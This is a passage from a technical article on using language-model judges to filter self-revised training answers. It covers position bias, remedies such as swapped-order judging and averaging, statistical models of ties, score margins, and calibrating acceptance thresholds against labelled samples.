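| Judge | First answer chosen both times | Second answer chosen both times | b from these counts | b estimated by Zhang and colleagues | Wins for an equally good revision in second place |
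|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38 | 68 | −0.29 | −0.22 | 55% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 27 | 273 | −1.16 | −1.14 | 76% |
| Claude-Haiku-4.5 | 1 | 794 | −3.34 | −4.70 | 99% |

The last column uses Zhang and colleagues' estimates and leaves out ties. All three judges lean towards the second answer, so putting the original first would let through too many revisions. DeepSeek-V4-Flash probably has a small bias, because an unbiased judge would produce a split as uneven as 38 to 68 less than 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues consider it effectively neutral, though, because their credible range for it includes zero.

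The two estimates for Claude-Haiku-4.5 differ because the count-based one depends on a single pair, and any magnitude from about 2.5 to 5 would fit. The Bayesian method is also less accurate when the bias is strong, and it returned 1.40 in a simulation where the true parameter was 2.0. The bias is still clearly very large. If the −4.70 estimate is right, a revision shown second would have to be 4.7 points worse than the original before its chance of winning fell to 50%. In a loop capped at ten rounds, this judge would accept almost nine revisions on average even if each one were a point worse than the last.

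Cai and colleagues collected more than 410,000 judgments from 21 judges, presenting every pair of answers in both orders. The pairs came from three public datasets with human preferences. The estimated bias varied widely in size, and some judges favoured the first answer while others favoured the second. Claude-Haiku-4.5 was among the five judges whose verdicts changed most often when the order changed. It was judging ordinary chatbot conversations, so its sensitivity to order isn't limited to summaries. Because the bias varies so much between judges, developers have to measure it for the judge they use, preferably on pairs of originals and revisions.

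### Random order

The remedy that needs the fewest calls, one per revision, is to decide at random which version comes first. This keeps the bias from pushing all the decisions the same way. The table shows how often a revision passes when b = 1.

| Procedure | Revision one point worse | Equally good | One point better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision always in the favoured position | 50% | 73% | 88% |
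| Revision always in the other position | 12% | 27% | 50% |
| Random order | 31% | 50% | 69% |
| Revision must win in both orders | 6% | 20% | 44% |
| One verdict from an unbiased judge | 27% | 50% | 73% |

Randomizing the order gives results close to an unbiased judge's on average, because undeserved advantages for some revisions roughly offset undeserved handicaps for others. The individual errors still go into the training set, though with b = 1 the damage is modest. In a refinement loop where every revision is a point worse, choosing the order at random in each round cuts the expected loss from 1 point to 0.45.

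If the judge is strongly biased, randomizing the order produces a filter that barely separates better revisions from worse ones. At the bias strength estimated for Claude-Haiku-4.5, a revision one point better than the original would pass 51% of the time, and a revision one point worse would pass 49% of the time. The overall acceptance rate would look reasonable even though position decided nearly every case. This is close to random selection, which did worse than no filter in Li and colleagues' experiments.

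### Requiring a win in both orders

Swapped judging with strict agreement shows the judge each pair in both orders and keeps a revision only if it wins both times. Among pairs where the two verdicts agree, the odds that the revision won are e²ᵈ, where d is the improvement in quality. These odds don't depend on the judge's position bias b, so a revision that is one point better wins 88% of these pairs however biased the judge is.

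The stronger the bias, the less often the verdicts from the two orders agree. At the strength estimated for Claude-Haiku-4.5, a revision one point better than the original would win in both orders only 2.4% of the time, and the two verdicts would conflict for nearly all the other pairs. The procedure would still accept few bad revisions, but it would also accept hardly any good ones.

Strict agreement also favours originals, because a revision has to win in both orders to replace the original. With b = 1, the original survives 80% of the time when the two are equally good. A developer may want this bias, since an unnecessary revision brings no benefit. This bias depends on treating every conflict between the two verdicts as a rejection of the revision, and there are other ways to handle conflicts.

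The procedure doesn't always need two calls. A revision that loses in one order can't pass, so the pipeline can skip the second call. When the two answers are equally good and b = 1, the pipeline averages 1.27 calls if it starts with the order that disadvantages the revision and 1.73 if it starts with the other. The same revisions pass either way, but stopping after a loss leaves it unknown whether the revision would have lost in the other order too.

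These percentages assume that the two verdicts are independent. But a judge may misread a pair the same way both times. Its verdicts then agree more often than the formula predicts, and both can be wrong. Swapping the order does not affect other biases, such as a preference for longer answers.

### Averaging the two orders

A pair of verdicts records only which version won in each order. Many judges can also supply a probability for each possible verdict. A pipeline can average the revision's probability of winning across the two orders and keep the revision if the average is above 50%.

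When b = 1, a revision that is 0.2 points better than the original has a 77% chance of being chosen in the favoured position and a 31% chance in the other. If the judge always picked the more likely choice, its two verdicts would conflict, and strict agreement would reject the revision. Averaging the two probabilities gives 54%, which is enough to keep it.

The pipeline can instead average the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which Cai and colleagues prove recovers d exactly under the model. A revision one point better has log-odds of 2 in one order and 0 in the other, which average to 1. The corresponding probabilities, 88% and 50%, average to 69%, which corresponds to log-odds of only 0.8. Averaging probabilities pulls every result towards 50%, more so when the bias is strong.

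The choice of average makes no difference to a filter that only picks a winner, because with two orders both averages favour the revision exactly when p₁ is greater than 1 − p₂. The choice matters if the filter requires a minimum margin or fits Bradley-Terry scores to several versions of an answer. Cai and colleagues show that averaged probabilities generally don't fit a single set of such scores, although the error is small when b is small.

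*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested how much it matters when researchers combine a judge's results from the two presentation orders. On RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with a known better answer, Llama-3.1-8B was 56.7% accurate when the researchers combined two finished verdicts and 73.1% when they combined the probabilities before choosing a verdict. On MT-Bench, the same change raised accuracy from 57.5% to 78.1%.

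Part of the gain comes from how ties were scored. A tie earned half a point, so the low figures reflect many undecided pairs as well as wrong choices. But the two methods give the same result whenever the verdicts agree, so the whole gain came from pairs with conflicting verdicts. If every conflict counted as a tie, the combined probabilities must have favored the better answer in at least 66% of those pairs on RewardBench and 71% on MT-Bench. A filter that rejects a revision whenever the verdicts conflict does not use the information in these probabilities.

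Averaging always needs two calls and access to the probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide. It also works less well if the judge reasons step by step before its verdict, because the reasoning often leaves nearly all the probability on one answer. On RewardBench, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's verdict probabilities, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.065 without reasoning and 0.002 with it. With so little spread, the probabilities add little to the verdict itself. The same paper found that reasoning made severe position bias more common.

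### Estimating the bias and subtracting it

If b is roughly the same for every pair, a pipeline can estimate it once by judging a sample of pairs in both orders. It can then judge the rest in one order and correct their log-odds for b. With b = 1, a revision needs a probability above 73% to pass if it is in the favoured position, and above 27% if it is in the other. Like averaging, this requires probabilities, because a bare verdict of "first" or "second" has no log-odds to correct.

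The sample of comparisons judged in both orders can be small. Cai and colleagues tested their method on their five most order-sensitive judges, keeping the swapped version of only 5% of the comparisons. It still predicted human preferences about as well as when it had both orders for every comparison, while a method that pooled the verdicts and ignored order did markedly worse. For the 731,000 revisions in Constitutional AI, swapping 5% would take about 768,000 calls, instead of nearly 1.5 million for swapping all of them.

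A refinement chain can provide some evidence of order bias even when the older version always comes first. Adding the log-odds that the original beats the first revision to the log-odds that the first revision beats the second, then subtracting the log-odds that the original beats the second, leaves b under the model because the quality differences cancel. But a judge with circular preferences would distort this estimate, so comparing pairs in both orders is safer.

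Subtraction's main weakness is that the bias may differ from pair to pair. GPT-4o-mini favoured the summary shown second overall, yet for 27 pairs it chose the one shown first in both orders. Random sampling probably doesn't explain this at temperature 0, and a constant b cannot produce conflicts in both directions. Cai and colleagues simulated this variation by giving each pair its own bias, with a standard deviation of 1 around the judge's average. The correlation between their ranking of ten items and the true ranking fell only slightly, from 0.97 to 0.93.

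A ranking can tolerate such errors because it draws on thousands of verdicts about the same few items, whereas a filter decides about each pair only once. With the same amount of variation, subtracting the average bias would leave enough error to reject about 16% of revisions that are one point better, even if the probabilities were otherwise exact. Averaging both orders avoids this problem because a bias specific to one pair raises the revision's log-odds in one order and lowers them by the same amount in the other.

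Better instructions can reduce the bias before any correction. Feng and colleagues lowered inconsistency by 16.1% by having judges write their own criteria first, but most of the inconsistency remained. A developer could also combine the two corrections by subtracting the estimated bias from every verdict and judging the pair again in the reverse order only when the corrected result is close to even.

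## What to do when neither version wins

A tie is an outcome in which the judge doesn't consistently favor either version, such as when its verdicts conflict after the versions swap positions. Some ties occur because the revision is no better or worse than the original. Others occur because the judge missed a difference or the pipeline discarded it. The best way for the filter to handle the prompt depends on what caused the tie.

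### Four sources of ties

Some revisions are exactly as good as their originals, for instance because they only change the wording. A better judge would also rate these as ties, so extra calls to the judge don't help. The developer can choose between the versions on other grounds, such as which is shorter.

In other cases one version is better, but the judge can't tell. A judge that is weak at mathematics may rate a proof with a gap the same as a revision that closes it. A stronger judge or more specific criteria could break this tie, but repeating the same question helps only if the judge sometimes notices the difference. People also find close pairs hard to compare. Feng and colleagues timed 20 researchers, who took an average of 10.4 minutes to compare two answers from the same model and 7.3 minutes to compare answers from models of very different ability.

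Ties also arise when a judge gives conflicting verdicts after the two versions swap places, and combining the probabilities from both orders can settle many of them. *TrustJudge* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with judges that can also call a tie. It adds up each outcome's probabilities across the two orders and picks the outcome with the largest sum. Suppose the revision's chances of winning, tying and losing are 60%, 30% and 10% in one order, and 30%, 25% and 45% in the other. The two verdicts conflict, but the sums are 90, 55 and 55, so the revision wins. With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, this method raised agreement with the known answers from 80.4% to 81.6%. That is weak evidence for the method, because a tie counted as an error on any pair with a known winner, and even random tie-breaking would have got some of those pairs right.

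Equal scores on a coarse scale are the easiest ties to avoid. Suppose a judge using a five-point scale gives the original a 40% chance of a 3 and a 60% chance of a 4, and the revision a 60% chance of a 4 and a 40% chance of a 5. The most likely score is 4 for both, so recording only that score produces a tie. If the judge samples its scores instead, the chance of a tie is the sum over all scores s of p₀(s) · p₁(s), where p₀ and p₁ are the original's and revision's chances of getting each score. Here it is 36%, and the revision scores higher the other 64% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) trains reward models on this chance of scoring strictly higher. Wang and colleagues average over the distribution, which here gives 3.6 for the original and 4.4 for the revision and removes the tie without another call to the judge. They also recommend a 100-point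 scale.

Many ties probably do not indicate equal quality. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined three datasets from arenas, where users compare answers from two chatbots. Draws made up 30% to 40% of the comparisons, yet rating systems predicted outcomes 1% to 3% better when they ignored draws than when they treated them as evidence that the chatbots were equally strong.

In a refinement loop, the first and last versions can also differ in quality even if every step was a tie. A judge that detects only differences of at least half a point can score the original as tied with the first revision, and the first revision as tied with the second, yet still rank the original above the second. Wang and colleagues found that patterns like this caused most of the inconsistencies in their judges' comparisons. Accepting the revision after each tie can therefore let undetected losses add up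 to a large one, while keeping the original prevents small gains from accumulating.

### Comparing the conventions

When neither version wins, a developer can keep the original, keep the revision, choose between them at random, discard the prompt or ask the judge again. In an invented example, a perfect judge compares 100 revisions with their originals and finds that 30 are better, 50 are equal and 20 are worse. The developer replaces the 20 worse revisions with their originals.

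| What happens to a tie | Revisions kept | Share that are improvements | Originals kept | Prompts dropped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original wins | 30 | 100% | 70 | 0 |
| The revision wins | 80 | 37.5% | 20 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 55 on average | about 55% | 45 on average | 0 |
| Discard the prompt | 30 | 100% | 20 | 50 |

Asking again changes nothing here, because a perfect judge returns the same 50 ties.

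The share of improvements makes the second convention look much worse than it is. An equal revision doesn't lower the quality of the data, so the first three rows give training sets of the same average quality. Letting the revision win replaces 50 answers without improving them. Discarding the prompt does more harm because it halves the dataset. It may also remove some of the best answers, since an excellent original is hard to improve.

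The low share does matter if the developer builds preference pairs from the kept revisions. With ties going to the revision, 50 of the 80 pairs would label one of two equal answers as better. In *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of such pairs on direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. For each sentence in a translation task, they sampled 32 translations and scored them automatically. The best and worst formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher one labelled as better. Adding the tied pairs made ordinary DPO worse at translation and, in a similar experiment, at summarization. When they labelled these pairs as ties and used a loss that allows for ties, performance did not drop. A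 pipeline that uses ordinary DPO should therefore leave ties out of its preference pairs, even if it keeps the revisions for supervised fine-tuning.

The choice of convention also affects quality when the judge makes mistakes. Suppose the judge misses half of the real differences, so that 15 of the 30 improvements and 10 of the 20 bad revisions look like ties. If every improvement gains a point and every bad revision loses one, giving ties to the original gains 15 points. Giving them to the revision gains 20, because the hidden improvements outnumber the hidden losses, and a coin flip gains 17.5 on average. If instead 20 revisions are better and 30 are worse, and the judge still misses half of each, giving ties to the original gains 10 points and giving them to the revision gains 5.

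The original should win ties when an undetected change is more likely to do harm than good, which may be the case late in a refinement loop. In Refine-n-Judge, Cayir and colleagues give ties to the original. They treat a revision of "around the same quality" as a failure, so a tie also ends the loop. In a first round, where most revisions are improvements, it could be better to give ties to the revision.

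Researchers who rank chatbots can count a tie as half a win for each side, as earlier rankings did according to *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024). A filter has to keep one whole version, so its nearest equivalent is the coin flip. A coin flip also happens unnoticed when the judge's instructions forbid ties or the judge rarely declares them. In *Chatbot Arena Meets Nuggets* (2025), for example, GPT-4.1 called only 4.25% of single-turn comparisons ties and often named a winner where people saw none.

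### Giving ties a probability

The Bradley-Terry model has no room for ties, since one answer always wins. Rao and Kupper extended it in 1967 by assuming that a judge cannot perceive small differences. With d as the revision's advantage in latent score and α as the threshold of perception,

P(revision wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(d − α)))

P(original wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(d + α)),

and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Setting α to zero gives back the Bradley-Terry model.

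Davidson's extension of 1970 starts from a different requirement, that allowing ties should not change the odds between winning and losing. Those odds stay at exp(d), and the chance of a tie is proportional to the geometric mean of the two chances of winning:

P(revision wins) = 1 / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2))

P(tie) = 2ν exp(−d/2) / (1 + exp(−d) + 2ν exp(−d/2)).

The parameter ν sets how often ties occur. Chen, Yang and colleagues chose α = ln 3 (about 1.1) and ν = 1 so that equally good answers tie half the time. The models then give these chances, rounded to the nearest percent.

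| Revision's advantage d | Rao-Kupper: win / tie / loss | Davidson: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% / 50% / 25% | 25% / 50% / 25% |
| 1 | 48% / 42% / 11% | 39% / 47% / 14% |
| 3 | 87% / 11% / 2% | 67% / 30% / 3% |

*Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) describes Davidson's model as gated. The first step determines whether there is a winner, and if there is, an ordinary Bradley-Terry choice determines which answer it is. So if the judge follows Davidson's model and its answers are independent, repeating the question until someone wins gives each answer the same chance of winning as forbidding ties would. For two equally good answers, that chance is 50%, and getting a winner takes two calls on average when ν = 1.

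Davidson's formula also describes conflicts under swapped judging. If the two verdicts are independent and the judge has order bias b, the chances of two wins, two losses and a conflict match the formula exactly, with 2d in place of d and

ν = (eᵇ + e⁻ᵇ) / 2.

ν is 1 for an unbiased judge and 1.54 for a judge with b = 1. The latter value gives the 61% conflict rate for equal answers described earlier. At the bias estimated for Claude-Haiku-4.5, ν is about 55, so a high tie rate can come entirely from the judge's bias.

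Asking the judge again is more useful in this setting. With b = 1, repeating the pair of calls until the verdicts agree takes four calls on average and raises the pass rate from 44% to 88% for a revision that is one point better than the original. An equally good revision passes 50% of the time, and one that is a point worse passes 12% of the time. The method needs a judge whose verdicts vary between calls, so it won't work at temperature 0.

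The models are approximations and can fit poorly. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) found that Davidson's model fitted benchmark results worse than simple conventions such as splitting or ignoring ties. Verdicts from language models may behave differently, but a developer should check the fit before relying on either formula.

### Requiring a margin

A filter can keep the revision only if it beats the original by more than a margin m, so that s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₀) > m. Any smaller lead counts as a tie, and the filter keeps the original. If the judge outputs probabilities, the developer can set the margin as a minimum probability that the revision is better. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a minimum of 75% corresponds to a lead of ln 3.

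The Rao-Kupper formula shows why a margin and a tie convention have similar effects. When ties go to the original, the revision passes with the same probability as if an ordinary Bradley-Terry judge had first deducted α points from its score. When ties go to the revision, it passes as if the judge had added α points. At α = ln 3, a revision with the same score as the original passes 25% of the time under the first convention and 75% under the second.

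| | Ties go to the original | No ties allowed | Ties go to the revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a revision one point better passes | 48% | 73% | 89% |
| Chance that an equal revision passes | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| Expected loss in a loop where every revision is one point worse | 0.12 | 0.37 | 1.10 |

The last row uses the earlier formula for a loop that stops at its first rejection. A large margin protects against bad revisions but also rejects many good ones, so it suits a model whose revisions make big improvements.

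The right m depends on how noisy the scores are. Suppose the judge's score for a given answer varies with a standard deviation of 0.5. The difference between the scores of two equally good answers then has a standard deviation of about 0.7, and if the noise is roughly normal, a margin of 1.2 lets through about 5% of equal revisions. Doubling every score changes which revisions clear the margin, so a margin set for one reward model won't carry over to another. Wang and colleagues use a similar tolerance and recommend a small positive value. Developers can adjust it without retraining the judge.

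A margin works only if similar answers get similar scores, and training on clear preferences alone may not produce this. Chen, Yang and colleagues examined the scores implied by their DPO models. When the model was trained only on clear pairs, its score differences averaged 8.2 on new clear pairs. On tied pairs they averaged close to zero, but with a standard deviation of 13.2, so many tied pairs had very large differences and no reasonable margin would have classed them as ties. Training with the Rao-Kupper loss and labelled ties reduced the standard deviation on tied pairs to 1.3, compared with an average difference of 2.9 on clear pairs. A separately trained reward model may behave differently, but *Reward Learning From Preference With Ties* (2024) also found that a model that leaves out ties gives biased estimates of preference strength.

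### Instructions that create ties

Developers often tell a judge to ignore length, formatting and polish, because judges tend to reward them. Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026), in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, tested whether such instructions also hide real differences. They paired a plain answer with one that displayed source titles, citation markers or similar signs of evidence. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could choose either answer or a tie.

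Zhao and colleagues distinguish three meanings of a tie:

- On pairs with the same content, a tie is correct, because only the presentation differs.
- On "soft" pairs, where the plain answer is only slightly more specific, a tie can be well calibrated. Human annotators mostly called these pairs ties as well.
- On "moderate" pairs, a tie is a failure. Both answers reach the same correct conclusion, but the one with citations omits a step of the supporting argument. Two annotators both preferred the plain answer in 91 of 100 cases.

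The researchers used five increasingly strict instructions. The table shows how often each judge picked the better answer on the moderate pairs. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Judge | No warning | Mild warning about citations | Ignore formatting, length and polish | Correctness first | Tie if both conclusions are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% | 99% | 2% |
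| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 97.5% | 91% | 71.5% | 11% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 99.5% | 96.5% | 82.5% | 79% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.5% | 97.5% | 89.5% | 90% | 25.5% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 99.5% | 97% | 43% | 52% |

The collapse in the last column is weak evidence about the judges, since that instruction makes a tie practically the required answer on these pairs. The "correctness first" column is more informative. Its instruction explicitly allowed judges to break ties by completeness of support, yet three of the five still called ties on at least a fifth of the comparisons. GPT-5.5 was almost unaffected, so the problem depends on the judge as well as the wording.

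Many of these ties would have disappeared if the answers had been shown in the other order. Under the "correctness first" instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 57 ties in 200 comparisons, spread over 42 pairs. It must have called a tie in only one order for 27 of those pairs, and it picked the better answer in the other order. The same calculation for DeepSeek V4-Flash gives 24 of 33 pairs. A filter could recover these cases by counting one win and one tie as a win, instead of requiring two wins.

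The warnings were still useful. Without a warning, GPT-5.5 chose the answer with citations 85.8% of the time on one set of pairs with identical content, and 50.5% of the time on the soft pairs, where that answer was slightly worse. The mild warning alone reduced the rate on the soft pairs to zero, and it lowered no judge's score on the moderate pairs by more than three percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues also tried a two-step procedure. One call reduces each answer to a record of its conclusions, supporting facts and missing steps, without the citations, and a second call compares the records. With this procedure, the five judges picked the better answer in 96.5% to 100% of comparisons on the moderate pairs. It costs more than five times as much as a single call. Because the first call lists missing steps, it may already be doing much of the judging.

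The study used constructed answers, not self-revisions, but revisions often add the kind of step that was missing from one answer in each moderate pair. If ties go to the original, a judge that overlooks such steps will reject real improvements, and if ties go to the revision, it will accept rewrites that dropped a step. Before running a filter, developers can test for this by deleting one step from each answer in a sample of good answers and counting how often the judge calls the full and shortened versions a tie.

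## Setting a fixed score for revisions to clear

The threshold rule avoids order bias and ties between the two versions, but the developer has to choose a threshold, and it has to represent roughly the same quality for every revision in the dataset. Whether it does depends partly on how the judge produces its scores.

### Prompted grades

The simplest score is a prompted grade, a number that a language model writes after reading the prompt, the answer and some marking instructions. For general questions, SELF has its model write an analysis of each answer and a rating from 1 to 10, and keeps answers rated at least 7. The only reason Lu and colleagues give for choosing 7 is that it balances quality against the amount of training data. SELF's filtering results come from mathematics, where the model judges answers correct or incorrect instead of rating them, so they are not evidence for a threshold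 of 7.

The paper is also unclear about which answer the model rates. In the main text, the model evaluates the revision, but a formula in the appendix applies the test to the feedback on the original. If the formula is right, SELF keeps revisions of good originals, whether or not the revisions are good.

Small models can be very poor at grading their own answers. In *Self-Judge*, Ye and Ng (2024) had five open models rate their own answers to 850 prompts and compared the ratings with GPT-4's. The average correlation was 0.11. It rose to 0.48 when the models could see a reference answer, but a self-revision pipeline rarely has one.

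### Expected grades

The expected grade is the average over a judge's score probabilities, the same average that can separate two answers with tied scores:

expected grade = Σ k · p(k),

where p(k) is the probability of grade k. Suppose a judge gives one revision a 45% chance of a 7, 35% of a 6 and 20% of a 5. The most likely grade is 7, but the expected grade is 6.25. Another revision has a 45% chance of a 7, 35% of an 8 and 20% of a 9, for an expected grade of 7.75. Both get a prompted grade of 7 if the judge writes its most likely token, and both pass at τ = 7. With expected grades, only the second passes.

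*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* tested whether judges that read two answers separately gave the better one a higher score. On RewardBench, using expected grades raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 84.0% to 88.0% and Llama-3.1-8B's from 72.2% to 79.3%. These tests measure how well the scores order answers, but a threshold depends on more than that order. SELF's model also writes an analysis before its rating. Written reasoning narrows the spread of grades, as it does with pairwise verdicts, so using an expected grade would probably add little to SELF.

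Ye and Ng built a judge called Self-J that outputs expected grades. To produce training data, each of the five models rated its own answers to 30,000 prompts while it could see a reference answer from GPT-4. Ye and Ng combined each rating with a measure of the answer's similarity to the reference, then trained a judge to predict the combined score without the reference. Its grades had an average correlation of 0.59 with GPT-4's ratings.

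Self-J applies its threshold when a model answers a user and withholds any answer that scores below it. Ye and Ng varied the threshold and found that when the system withheld more answers, the average quality of the rest rose. They also used the threshold to decide which answers the model should revise, and this improved the average slightly. They don't recommend a particular threshold.

Ye and Ng adjusted the combined scores used to train Self-J so that each value from 1 to 10 was equally common. A training score of 7 therefore means that the answer ranked above roughly 60% of the training answers, however good or bad those were.

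### Reward-model scores

A reward model outputs a score directly. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) sets out the assumptions behind these scores. Every answer has a fixed utility for its prompt. Each annotator adds a personal bias to each answer's utility and picks the answer with the higher total, and the differences between these biases follow a logistic distribution. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the chance that an annotator prefers one answer to another, with the utilities as latent scores.

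Only the differences between these scores are meaningful, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to rank answers correctly, and they propose training it as an ordinary classifier. Any transformation that preserves the order of the scores would leave the ranking unchanged, but it could move a revision across the threshold τ.

As noted earlier, training also leaves each prompt's scores free to shift by their own constant, c(x):

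s′(x, y) = s(x, y) + c(x).

The constant cancels when a revision is compared with its original:

s′(x, y₁) − s′(x, y₀) = s(x, y₁) + c(x) − s(x, y₀) − c(x) = s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₀).

But if c is 3 for a cooking question and −3 for a coding question, revisions that score 7 under s will score 10 under s′ for the cooking question and 4 for the coding question.

The constants aren't completely arbitrary in practice, because one neural network scores every prompt and tends to give similar prompts similar constants. But annotators never checked that consistency. They could check it by comparing answers to different prompts, which Sun and colleagues suggest as a way to train better reward models. Such a comparison depends on the difference between the two prompts' constants, which would cancel if both answers were to the same prompt. With enough comparisons linking the prompts, only one constant for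 the whole dataset would remain unknown, and a few labelled examples could determine it.

### How much of a score comes from the prompt

The prompt effect is the part of a score that all answers to the same prompt share. A prompted grade could in principle avoid arbitrary prompt effects, since a rubric can describe what each number means. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) tested this by having GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts from 0 to 100. Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the scores, and differences between answers to the same prompt made up the other 26%. GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct scores, and two answers to the same prompt received the same score two-thirds of the time.

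A large prompt effect isn't necessarily an error. If a prompt is so easy that every answer is good, every answer should pass. The reference labels that Landesberg used as the measure of quality varied even more by prompt, with 81% of their variance between prompts. For a threshold, it matters whether the judge and the labels rate the same prompts highly.

They agree only moderately. The correlation between scores and labels was 0.47 across all answers and 0.27 within prompts. The overall figure combines the two levels, roughly as

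0.47 = √(0.74 × 0.81) · r + √(0.26 × 0.19) · 0.27,

where r is the correlation between the judge's average score for each prompt and the average label. Solving for r gives 0.53. The labels therefore account for only about 28% of the variance in the judge's prompt averages. The labels are imperfect too, so the judge isn't responsible for all the rest.

Two of Landesberg's answers came from the same model with the same instructions, one from that model with different instructions, and one from a larger model. None was a revision of another. A revision that keeps most of the original's wording would probably differ less from it than these answers differ from one another, so the prompt would account for a larger share of the variance. That share would be smaller in a pipeline that turns many failed answers into good ones, or in a dataset of very similar prompts.

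Ye and Ng's results for actual revisions are consistent with this. They had the chatbot WizardLM-13B revise all its answers, and GPT-4 rated the original and revised versions out of ten.

| Type of prompt | Average original | Average revision |
|---|---|---|
| Academic | 7.91 | 8.01 |
| Everyday questions | 7.08 | 7.15 |
| Coding | 5.67 | 5.84 |

Average scores for academic and coding prompts differ by more than two points, while revision raised scores by 0.16 on average. These averages are not enough to calculate a variance split, because large gains and losses may have cancelled out, but they suggest that revision scores also depend heavily on the prompt. The 74% comes from Landesberg's judge and dataset, so a developer should measure the share again on originals and revisions.

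### An easy prompt and a hard prompt

To see how such a prompt effect influences a threshold, we can measure scores in units of their total standard deviation and set τ at the average score, 0. Landesberg's split then gives a standard deviation of √0.74 = 0.86 between prompts and √0.26 = 0.51 within a prompt.

| Revision | Prompt effect | Difference from the prompt's average | Score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
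| Below-average answer to an easy prompt | +0.86 | −0.51 | +0.35 | Passes |
| Above-average answer to a hard prompt | −0.86 | +0.51 | −0.35 | Fails |

If scores are normally distributed, about 95% of answers to the easy prompt pass and about 5% of answers to the hard prompt do. The revision that passes may also have lowered the score, by 1.02 if its original was 0.51 above the prompt's average. A revision of an answer 0.51 below the hard prompt's average could raise the score by 1.02 and still fail.

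Suppose revisions are no better than originals on average, and their scores vary independently around the prompt's average. The threshold then keeps 62% of the revisions that score higher than their originals and 38% of those that score lower. A coin flip would keep 50% of each. This is a problem only for a developer who expects the threshold to detect improvement, which it isn't designed to do. The threshold also fills the training set with revisions of easy prompts.

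### Scoring the original as well

The score-difference rule removes the prompt effect. Write each score as the prompt effect c(x), plus the answer's own quality q, plus an error e. The prompt effect cancels in the subtraction:

s(x, y₁) − s(x, y₀) = (q₁ − q₀) + (e₁ − e₀).

Subtracting the original's score from the revision's means the result contains the noise of two scores instead of one. With Landesberg's split and independent errors, the subtraction is still worthwhile if the aim is to find improvements. It removes a prompt effect with a variance of 0.74, while the second score's error adds at most 0.26, because scoring errors are part of the variation within prompts. The added error is probably smaller for revisions, because an original and its revision share text. If the judge misreads a shared passage the same way both times, that mistake also cancels.

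Coarse scores are a more serious problem. GPT-5 gave both answers the same score in two-thirds of Landesberg's pairs. The score-difference rule would keep the original in all those cases, even though GPT-5 called far fewer ties when it read both answers together. The rule also sets no minimum standard, and a developer who needs one has to find out what the scores mean.

### Calibrating the threshold

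Calibration establishes what a score means by checking it against trusted labels. *From Scores to Signs* (Sood, 2026) describes a procedure in which a cheap judge scores everything, a trusted source labels a small sample, and a fitted curve relates the scores to the labels. Sood uses it to estimate how often one model beats another, but it is easy to adapt for setting a threshold.

1. Draw a random sample of revisions from the pipeline. Have people or a stronger judge label each one as acceptable or not, without seeing its score.
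2. Work out the share of acceptable revisions at each score. If the shares jump around because the sample is small, fit a curve that never falls as the score rises, a method called isotonic regression.
3. Choose the threshold, then test it on labelled revisions that played no part in the choice.
4. Check the shares separately for each type of prompt.
5. Repeat the process if the judge, the rubric or the model that writes the revisions changes.

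An invented sample of 400 revisions shows how to choose the threshold.

| Score | Revisions | Acceptable | Share acceptable at this score | Share acceptable among everything kept with the threshold here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 or 10 | 60 | 57 | 95% | 95% |
| 8 | 120 | 102 | 85% | 88% |
| 7 | 120 | 78 | 65% | 79% |
| 6 | 60 | 24 | 40% | 72.5% |
| 5 or lower | 40 | 6 | 15% | 67% |

The last column makes a threshold of 7 look better than it is. At that threshold, 79% of the kept revisions are acceptable, but only 65% of the revisions added by lowering it from 8 to 7 are. If a bad revision does k times as much harm as a good one does good, revisions with a given score are worth keeping only when more than k / (1 + k) of them are acceptable. At k = 2 the minimum is 67%, so the threshold should be 8.

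That conclusion is uncertain, because a share of 65% from 120 labels has a standard error of 4.4 percentage points. The developer would need about 480 labels at that score to halve the error. Collecting the extra labels near the likely threshold makes sense, as long as the developer reweights the totals afterwards.

Checking by prompt type may change the decision again. Suppose that of the 120 revisions that scored 7, 60 answer coding prompts and 60 answer other prompts. If 27 of the coding revisions and 51 of the others are acceptable, a coding revision that scores 7 has a 45% chance of being acceptable, compared with 85% for the others, so no single threshold suits both groups.

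A single rising curve can't fix this because it rescales the scores without changing the order of any two revisions. It shows where to put the threshold but doesn't improve the judge. When Landesberg applied this kind of calibration to five judges, their overall correlation with the labels rose by about 23% on average, but the benefit from using them to choose the best of several answers hardly changed. Sood suggests letting the curve depend on features such as topic or length, which can change the order of revisions, though not always for the better. When Landesberg added length, the judges picked slightly better answers overall, but their scores agreed less often with the labels about which of two answers was better.

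A new generator requires new calibration even if the judge behaves as before. In the example, about two-thirds of revisions are acceptable. If a weaker model wrote revisions of which only 40% were acceptable, and the judge graded good and bad ones as before, the acceptable share among revisions scoring 7 would fall from 65% to 38%. In SELF, the same model writes and rates the revisions, and it changes after each round of training, but the paper gives only one threshold.

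### One threshold, several thresholds or a percentile

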